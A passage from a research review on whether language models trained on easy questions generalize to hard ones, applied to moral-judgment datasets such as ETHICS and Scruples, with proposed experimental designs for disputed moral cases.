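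Kordi and colleagues suggest this explanation for the earlier results. It is plausible but can't fully account for them. When Hase and colleagues sorted questions by how well smaller models answered them, training on easy questions still recovered most of the gap. Their main method also only added examples to the prompt, which left the model unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the model and can damage its existing abilities, which might explain some of the losses that Kordi and colleagues found.

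The two studies also measured success differently. If neither easy nor hard training helps on a dataset, a comparison with the untrained model shows no transfer, but the share of the gap recovered is meaningless because its denominator is near zero.

Two studies can use the same dataset and define easy and hard differently. Kordi and colleagues used only Level 5 problems from MATH, so every problem in their easiest bin would have counted as hard for Sun and colleagues.

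### Experiments from 2026

Researchers can avoid arguing about scales by building the difficulty into the questions. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, generated arithmetic word problems with a known number of reasoning steps. They trained models by reinforcement learning on problems with one to five steps, then tested them on problems with more steps.

| Model | 6 steps, before → after | 11 or more steps, before → after |
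|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 16% → 87% | 3% → 27% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 70% → 98% | 44% → 87% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 59% → 81% | 20% → 28% |

The two smallest models learned to solve slightly longer problems but still failed most of the longest ones. The 3-billion-parameter model did well on both. So how well training on easy problems transfers to harder ones depends on the model as well as the gap in difficulty. The training method also mattered. On two other tasks, fine-tuning on worked solutions sometimes left models worse at hard problems than before training. Presenting the training problems in order from easy to hard made no consistent difference.

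Two other reinforcement-learning experiments seem to contradict each other. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* reports that training on MATH levels 1 to 3 worked about as well as training on all five levels. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29.0 percent of Level 4 problems after training on levels 1 to 3, compared with 12.5 percent after training on all five. But in *Chart-RL* (2026), which trained models to answer questions about charts, training on easy tasks lowered scores on two tests by about 1 percent, while training on hard tasks raised them by 16.8 and 11.5 percent.

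"Hard" probably meant different things for these models. In GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method used in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a model answers each question several times and training favors the answers that score above the group's average. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the model has nothing to learn from. With eight answers, each with probability *p* of being right, the chance of a useful mixture is

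1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸.

The chance that eight independent attempts at a question include both right and wrong answers is 8 percent if the model gets it right 1 percent of the time, 83 percent at an accuracy of 20 percent, and 57 percent at 90 percent. The hard chart tasks started at an accuracy of about 20 percent, and the easy ones leveled off at around 90 percent. The hardest competition problems may have been almost impossible for a small model, so it learned little from them.

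Difficulty matters much less when a model learns from a stronger one. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which a student model writes its own solutions and a teacher model gives feedback on every token. They trained students on 25,000 math problems that the teacher solved in all four attempts, 25,000 that it solved in none, or a random selection. All three groups reached nearly the same accuracy. Even grade-school problems produced over 80 percent of the usual improvement. But the method requires a teacher that is better than the student, so the results don't show how people could supervise a model on questions too hard for them.

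### What a usable scale needs

A scale of difficulty should put questions in roughly the same order for different test-takers. When Kordi and colleagues refitted their scale to a random quarter of the models, the new order correlated with the original at 0.998 or more. But each quarter contained over a thousand models from the same leaderboard, so the result shows only that the scale is reliable for models of that kind. Its weak correlations with human measures suggest that it doesn't describe how hard the questions are for people.

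Scales based on a single model are much less reliable. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked a small model 1,023 MATH problems and counted a problem as hard if the model solved it at most 10 percent of the time. They estimate that if the same model were tested twice, with eight answers per problem each time, only 63 percent of the problems counted as hard in either round would be counted as hard in both. With 16 answers it would be 73 percent, and reaching 90 percent would take about 242. The exact numbers depend on how many problems lie near the cutoff, but a developer who samples each question a handful of times will misclassify many of them.

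The easy and hard questions should also cover the same subject, or a model might fail the hard ones because they are about something else. BBH mixes many kinds of task, and MMLU-Pro mixes academic subjects, so some of the poor transfer between their difficulty bins may come from a change of task or subject. The word problems that Mordig and colleagues generated differ mainly in length, which makes their results easier to interpret.

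Even a change of format can prevent transfer. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) trained models to work out how quickly someone could finish a task when some steps can happen at the same time. Most training methods that used only simple problems also improved performance on complex ones. But training on the same problems written as graphs or computer code did not reliably help with the versions in ordinary English. In a similar test with physics problems, a model solved 47.5 percent of the English versions after training on English, and 28.0 percent after training on code.

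Researchers can reduce this problem by ranking questions by difficulty separately within each subject and format. For moral questions, they would need to avoid, for example, training a model on questions about lying and testing it on questions about organ transplants.

Finally, the hardest questions need reliable answer keys. An error in the key can make an easy question look hard, because capable models' correct answers will be marked wrong. Kordi and colleagues looked for such errors in their hardest bins and found few. In GSM8K's hardest bin, five questions had wrong answers, less than 4 percent of the bin.

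Random mistakes in the answer key need not change the share recovered. If the questions behind the earlier scores of 60, 76 and 80 percent have two options and 20 percent of the labels are wrong at random, the measured scores become 56, 65.6 and 68 percent. The share is still 9.6/12, or 80 percent. Systematic mistakes can do more harm. If the hard-trained copy learns the labelers' mistakes and matches 80 percent of their labels, while the other two measured scores stay the same, the share falls to 9.6/24, or 40 percent. Easy training would then look worse only because it did not teach the model to repeat those mistakes.

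Hase and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong labels by deliberately mislabeling some of their training questions. Models trained on easy questions with 10 percent wrong labels did better on a hard test than models trained on hard questions with 20 percent wrong labels. Such error rates are realistic, since even people who have or are pursuing PhDs can get up to 40 percent of sufficiently specialized physics problems wrong. To grade the models, however, Hase and colleagues still needed hard questions that people had labeled reliably. They caution that their results may not extend to questions that people cannot label accurately however hard they try.

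## Can the markers sort moral data from easy to hard?

An easy-to-hard experiment needs reliable labels for its hard cases. Getting them is seldom a problem in mathematics, but when people answer a moral question slowly, waver or disagree, the correct label is usually less certain too.

### A ceiling on accuracy

Suppose an experimenter sorts cases by how much raters disagree. On each easy case 95 percent of raters give the majority answer, and on each hard case 60 percent do. The experimenter grades a model against one randomly chosen rater's answer per case. A model that always gives the majority answer will score 95 percent on the easy cases and 60 percent on the hard ones, so a 35-point drop doesn't necessarily mean that a model failed to generalize.

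Using the majority answer of several raters as the label raises the best score a model could expect, but only slowly as raters are added. The table gives this score, assuming raters answer independently.

| Raters per case | Easy cases (95–5) | Hard cases (60–40) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 60% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 68% |
| 25 | 100% | 85% |

Experimenters can correct for the ceiling by calculating how much of the gap between guessing and the best possible score a model covers. If each case has one rater and guessing scores 50 percent, the best possible score might be 95 percent on easy cases and 60 percent on hard ones. A model that scores 90 percent on the easy cases and 57 percent on the hard ones has then covered 40 of 45 points (89 percent) and 7 of 10 points (70 percent). But a test with 1,000 hard cases has a margin of error of about three points either way, which is large compared with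 a ten-point gap, so the 70 percent could be anything from 40 to 100.

It also helps to compare the easy-trained copy with a hard-trained one, as Hase and colleagues did, because both copies face the same ceiling. But on disputed cases, the hard-trained copy mostly learns what the majority thinks, so the share recovered measures how well easy training teaches a model to predict majority opinion.

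### ETHICS and its harder test set

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. In the commonsense part, a model predicts whether a described action was clearly wrong. ETHICS has both a normal test set and a "Hard Test" set, so it seems suited to an easy-to-hard experiment.

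However, Hendrycks and colleagues set out to exclude disputed cases from both sets. They avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing. For justice, duties and short commonsense examples, they kept an example only if at least four of the five workers who relabeled it agreed. They took longer stories from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault, and kept only those with at least 100 votes and 95 percent of the votes on the same side.

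Some disputed cases could still get through. If the public splits 60–40 on a case, at least four of five raters would agree about 42 percent of the time, and in about a fifth of those instances they would agree on the less popular answer. Few such cases probably reached the raters, since the writers had been asked for clear ones.

To choose the Hard Test examples, Hendrycks and colleagues trained two small language models, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa, on four fifths of the candidates and tested them on the rest. They did this five times with different splits and kept the examples the two models predicted worst. They wanted to remove examples that a model could get right from superficial cues, such as particular words. The table shows accuracy on the commonsense examples, where guessing scores 50 percent.

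| Model | Normal test | Hard Test |
|---|---|---|
| Word averaging (ignores word order) | 62.9% | 44.0% |
| BERT-base | 86.5% | 48.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4% | 63.4% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 85.1% | 59.0% |
| GPT-3 (examples in the prompt only) | 73.3% | 66.0% |

The word-averaging model does worse than guessing on the Hard Test, presumably because the wording of many of these examples points to the wrong answer. GPT-3 does worse than BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on the normal test but better than all of them on the hard one. DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa are smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa, so the Hard Test probably contains what that family of models finds hard. (GPT-3 did not come first on the other four parts of ETHICS.)

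The Hard Test may also contain more labeling mistakes, since models' errors on mislabeled examples make those examples look hard. Hendrycks and colleagues mention an extra round of consensus checks only for the normal test.

*Ethic-BERT* (2025) nevertheless presents the Hard Test as a measure of deeper moral reasoning about complex scenarios. The selection method doesn't support this, because small models can misjudge cases that people find obvious. In one example, a BERT model's estimate of the probability that someone had clearly acted wrongly fell from 55 to 46 percent when a woman's name was changed from Lauren to Ruth.

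Some of the examples hardly involve a moral question. *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024) points out that the "utilitarianism" examples test judgments about how pleasant scenarios are. One compares learning that you have cancer on your birthday with learning it on your wedding day. People might find that comparison difficult, but not because of a moral conflict.

Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 Reddit stories on which votes were split roughly evenly. They left these stories unlabeled and used them to test whether models were less certain about disputed stories than about clear ones. Given one story of each kind, RoBERTa-large was less certain about the disputed one 69 percent of the time. The figures for BERT-large and ALBERT-xxlarge were 58 and 56 percent, not much better than chance.

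### Scruples and its split verdicts

In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) kept the split verdicts. They collected 32,766 stories from the same forum, with 626,714 verdicts on who was in the wrong, and used models to predict how the verdicts were distributed. They also had workers compare 10,000 pairs of briefly described actions and pick the less ethical one. In one pair, the actions were putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs and telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in the library.

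Lourie and colleagues also estimated the highest score a predictor could be expected to reach. They imagined a perfect predictor that knows what share of the community would give each verdict, but not which members happened to comment. The table gives F1 scores on the test sets.

| | Stories | Pairs of actions |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| People | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Perfect predictor (estimated) | 0.71 | 0.85 |

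The perfect predictor gets only 0.71 on the stories, but RoBERTa is so far below this that disagreement can't explain most of its errors. Lourie and colleagues suspect that the model had trouble understanding complicated stories, since it did nearly as well as people on the short pairs. That is plausible, although the scores aren't directly comparable, because the stories have five possible verdicts and the pairs have two. A model that moved from the pairs to the stories would therefore face harder reading as well as harder moral questions.

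Scruples also makes a useful distinction between controversy and a model's own uncertainty. A probability of 50 percent can mean either that the model predicts an even split, or that it predicts agreement but not which side people will agree on. Lourie and colleagues changed the model's last step so that it outputs a range of plausible splits. A narrow range around 50 percent predicts controversy, while a wide range means that the model's prediction is uncertain.

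Researchers could use Scruples to sort stories by disagreement, but only those with many verdicts. Half of the stories have eight or fewer, and with eight verdicts the margin of error on an even split is about 35 percentage points either way.

### Weak supervisors are not moral disagreement

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied the related problem of how people could supervise AI models more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they used a small model to supervise a large one. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels. They then calculated how much of the gap the large model closed between the small model's score and the score of a large model trained on correct labels.

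Their 22 language datasets included four parts of ETHICS (justice, duties, virtues and well-being). On the median dataset, the largest models often closed more than half of the gap, but the largest model closed only about 25 percent of it when trained by the smallest supervisor. That share rose to nearly 80 percent when the training also encouraged the large model to trust its own predictions where they contradicted the supervisor's.

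These are historical results from the GPT-4 family, and they don't show how well the method worked on moral questions. Burns and colleagues replaced the dataset names in their graphs with numbers, so readers can't tell which results come from ETHICS.

Even excellent results on ETHICS would be weak evidence about disputed cases. The small model's mistakes are mostly misreadings of cases that people find clear. A larger model that understands these cases can correct the mistakes because people agree on the answers. When people disagree about a case because they weigh values differently, there is no agreed answer for a larger model to find, however well it understands the case.

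The kind of mistakes a supervisor makes also matters. Burns and colleagues introduced the same number of errors into correct labels in several ways, for example at random or only for the longest texts, and the results varied widely. In a simpler experiment with random errors, the trained model became much more accurate than its labels. When the model could easily reproduce the supervisor's errors, it hardly improved on the supervisor. Mistakes that many people share, such as favoring their own group, are systematic, so a capable model could probably learn them too.

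The method worked worst at predicting which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, where the larger model usually closed only about 10 percent of the gap.

Burns and colleagues also tested easy-to-hard generalization on some of the language datasets. They ranked each example's difficulty by the smallest model that reliably got it right. Adding harder training examples generally improved accuracy, though large models trained on easy examples often did well.

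### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a model on moral cases people agree about and tests it on cases they dispute.

*MoralReason* (2025) comes closest to testing easy-to-hard generalization, but its training scenarios were as ambiguous as its test scenarios. It takes the 680 ambiguous scenarios written by Scherrer and colleagues, adds reasoning in the style of utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, and uses reinforcement learning to train models to follow one of these theories. On unseen scenarios, alignment scores rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology. This approach offers a way to get more secure labels, because people who disagree about what is right can often agree about what a utilitarian would say.

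*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) instead tests transfer across topics. It trains some models only on examples about harassment or illegal acts, then measures how often they agree with statements typical of different ethical theories.

The missing experiment would also need the usual comparison with an untrained copy, because models may already be able to give most of the agreed answers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), a method that uses no human labels raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on the justice and duties parts of ETHICS from below 80 percent to 94 percent.

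### The markers as scales

Each marker ranks something slightly different and tends to select a different kind of hard case.

| Marker | What it ranks | Reliability | Main confounds | Hard cases it tends to select |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | Cases, averaged over people | Poor for single answers, good for averages of dozens | Text length, caution, giving up | Close calls and long texts |
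| Response conflict | Clashing and agreeing versions of a case | Better for groups than for individuals | Researchers' assumptions about which rule applies | Value conflicts |
| Low confidence, felt difficulty | Cases for one person | Fair, after rescaling each person's ratings | Popularity of the answer, moral conviction | Close calls and upsetting choices |
| Closeness | Pairs of options for one person | Fair, with many answers per person | People who don't add up points | Value conflicts |
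| Instability | Cases for one person | Poor without many repetitions | Inattention, fatigue | Close calls, and perhaps indeterminate cases |
| Rater disagreement | Cases in one population | Poor with three raters, fair with 50 | Factual disputes, vague wording | Differences in values between people |
| Reasoning-trace length | Cases for one model | Good when averaged over similar cases | Writing habits, settings, repetition | Long or intricate cases |
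| Variation across a model's samples | Cases for one model | Fair, if the prompts vary too | Temperature, training that makes models decisive | Oddly worded cases |
| Models' errors | Cases for many models | Very good with thousands of models | Mistakes in the answer key | Misleading or mislabeled cases |

The choice of marker changes which cases count as hard. In the study by Rosas and colleagues, response time and reported conflict correlated at only 0.28. If two markers with that correlation are normally distributed, about 42 percent of the cases in one marker's hardest 30 percent will also be in the other's, compared with 30 percent by chance. Averaging over many people would probably increase the overlap.

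The most useful pair of markers is probably disagreement between raters and whether each rater gives the same answer on a retest. Researchers could train a model on cases where people agree and repeat their answers, then test it separately on disputed cases where people stick to their answers and disputed cases where they change them. When people change their answers, they may have no stable view for the model to predict.

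Chen and colleagues' 135 Reddit dilemmas are too few for training but would make a reasonable test set for this, although someone would first have to run the retest. Each dilemma has at least 50 verdicts, so the margin of error on the share of people giving a particular verdict is at most about 14 percentage points.

Markers based on models are cheaper but need more checks. Scherrer and colleagues asked each question in six forms and measured how much a model's answers differed between forms and how uncertain the model was within each form. If the answers are confident each time but change with the wording, the model is probably reacting to the wording. If the model is uncertain in every form, it is more likely to be uncertain about the case itself.

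When a model rates difficulty directly, text length can again distort the ratings. Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 compare many pairs of questions, choosing the easier one in each, and turned the results into a ranking. The ranking matched human difficulty levels fairly well for competition mathematics. On some language tasks, it tended to place longer questions as harder, even though the extra context may have made them easier for small models.

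Sorting cases by models' errors, as Kordi and colleagues did, requires an answer key. If the key is the majority label, a model's "error" may just be a minority opinion, so the scale would partly measure disagreement again. Disagreement between models, which Madur measured, requires no key, but it doesn't show whether people find a case hard.

### Why matching the majority is not better judgment

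The majority answer can arguably be used as the label even on disputed cases. If each rater has a 60 percent chance of being right and raters judge independently, the majority of 101 raters will be right about 98 percent of the time. A 60–40 split would then be strong evidence for the popular answer.

But the same split would occur if every rater had a 40 percent chance of being right, perhaps because they share a bias, and then the majority would be wrong about 98 percent of the time. We can't tell from the votes which of these is true. If people disagree because they weigh values differently, there may be no single right answer.

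A model that differs from the majority on disputed cases may therefore have generalized badly, or it may have applied widely shared principles more consistently than people do. For example, a model trained on easy cases about saving lives might approve of the vaccine that many people oppose even though it would save more lives than it took. Grading the model against the majority would count this as an error. A model that matches the majority may just be good at predicting opinion.

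Models and people can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. In Machidon's study, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT each agreed with the majority label on 88 or 89 percent of cases. But on questions about duties, the principles that models and people selected overlapped by only 0.235, where 1 means identical selections.

### Designs that could work

The following designs avoid treating the majority's answer to a disputed case as the truth.

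#### Varying the stakes

Researchers can set the difficulty in advance by changing one number in an otherwise fixed case. For example, in a case about kidney patients C and D, they could vary the years D would gain from one to sixty. Most people will presumably favor C at the low end of that range and D at the high end.

1. Ask people about many values in the range, and record where each person switches from C to D.
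2. Train the model on the values at which at least 95 percent of people agree.
3. Test it on the values in between.
4. Count how often its choice changes as D's years increase.

People can agree that an extra year doesn't weaken D's claim, even if they never agree about what to do when D would gain 20 years. A model that chooses D at 18 years, C at 21 and D again at 24 has therefore made a mistake, wherever the right boundary lies. The cases also have the same length and subject, so neither can explain a difference in performance.

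Success would show that the model weighs the considerations consistently between the clear cases. This is a fairly easy test, since a model could pass by applying any fixed cutoff. A stricter version would train the model on trade-offs between years of life and dependents, then test it on trade-offs between years of life and waiting time. Neither version could show that the model puts the boundary in the right place.

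#### From one person's clear choices to their close ones

A case that divides the public may still have a definite answer for one person, and researchers can use that answer as the label.

1. Have one person judge several hundred pairs of patients, and repeat some of the pairs ten times over several weeks.
2. Estimate the person's weights from the pairs that were not repeated, and rank all the pairs by closeness.
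3. Train one copy of the model on the clear pairs and another on equally many close pairs, leaving out the repeated ones.
4. Test both copies on the close repeated pairs that the person answered the same way at least nine times out of ten.

At least nine of ten coin tosses would match only about 2 percent of the time, so few of these labels would be due to chance.

The clear-trained copy would have a difficult task. Ruth and Ben, the two imaginary participants from earlier, weigh years of life and dependents very differently, but both strongly prefer patient A to patient B. A model trained only on choices like that one could hardly distinguish Ruth from Ben. To predict their close choices, it would have to combine small hints in their clear choices with what it had already learned about how people's values fit together.

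However, if someone always gives the same answer to a seemingly close pair, the pair may not be close for them. They may be following a rule that the weights don't capture, such as always favoring the patient with dependents. A model that succeeds on these pairs may then have learned the rule, which would still be useful.

Some people will be poor subjects for this experiment. Keswani and colleagues found that models made 5 to 16 percent more errors in predicting the responses of participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, and that these errors increased over time. Even with a stable participant, success would show only that the model can extend that person's values to new cases, and those values could be bad.

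#### Scoring against the full spread of answers

Instead of choosing one label for a disputed case, researchers can ask the model to predict how people's answers will divide. They can train it on cases where people nearly all agree, collect at least 50 answers to each test case, and score the predictions with cross-entropy,

−Σ *p* log₂ *q*,

where *p* is the share of people who give each answer and *q* is the share the model predicts. Lower scores are better. For a case that splits 60–40, the best possible score is 0.97.

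| Predicted split | Accuracy against single raters | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 95–5 | 60% | 1.77 |
| 60–40 | 60% | 0.97 |
| 50–50 | 50% | 1.00 |

Accuracy treats the first two predictions as equally good, although the first badly underestimates the disagreement. Cross-entropy penalizes it heavily.

A model trained only on near-unanimous cases might learn to predict near-unanimity everywhere. If it instead correctly predicted disagreement on disputed cases, that would show it can recognize when considerations lead people to different answers, without having trained on examples of disagreement. Current models may do this poorly. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* reports that they tend to approximate the majority's view and miss the range of opinion on disputed dilemmas, though prompting them to consider more values substantially reduced the problem.

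This design tests whether a model can forecast moral opinion. A good pollster can do that without knowing who is right.

#### An agreed principle and a long chain of facts

Researchers can also make a case hard to work out while keeping the values simple. Suppose a hospital has one dose of an antidote and two patients. One will die without it and the other will recover anyway. Almost everyone will agree that the first patient should get the dose. In the hard version, the text doesn't state who will recover, so the reader has to work it out from a dozen linked facts about what each patient swallowed, when, and which other drugs they take.

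The researchers would first confirm that at least 95 percent of raters agree on the short version. They would then generate versions with different numbers of steps, train the model on those with one to three steps, and test it on those with eight or more. They could add irrelevant facts to the easy versions to keep the lengths equal. They should also ask the model a purely factual question about each case: which patient will die without the antidote? If it answers incorrectly, the chain of facts was too hard for it, but if it answers correctly and still gives the dose to the wrong patient, it has failed to apply the principle.

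This is the only one of the four designs in which graders can check the answer to every hard case. Success would show that a model can apply a principle it learned from simple cases when the relevant facts are hard to establish, as real decisions often require. The cases contain no conflicts between values, so they don't test how the model handles such conflicts.
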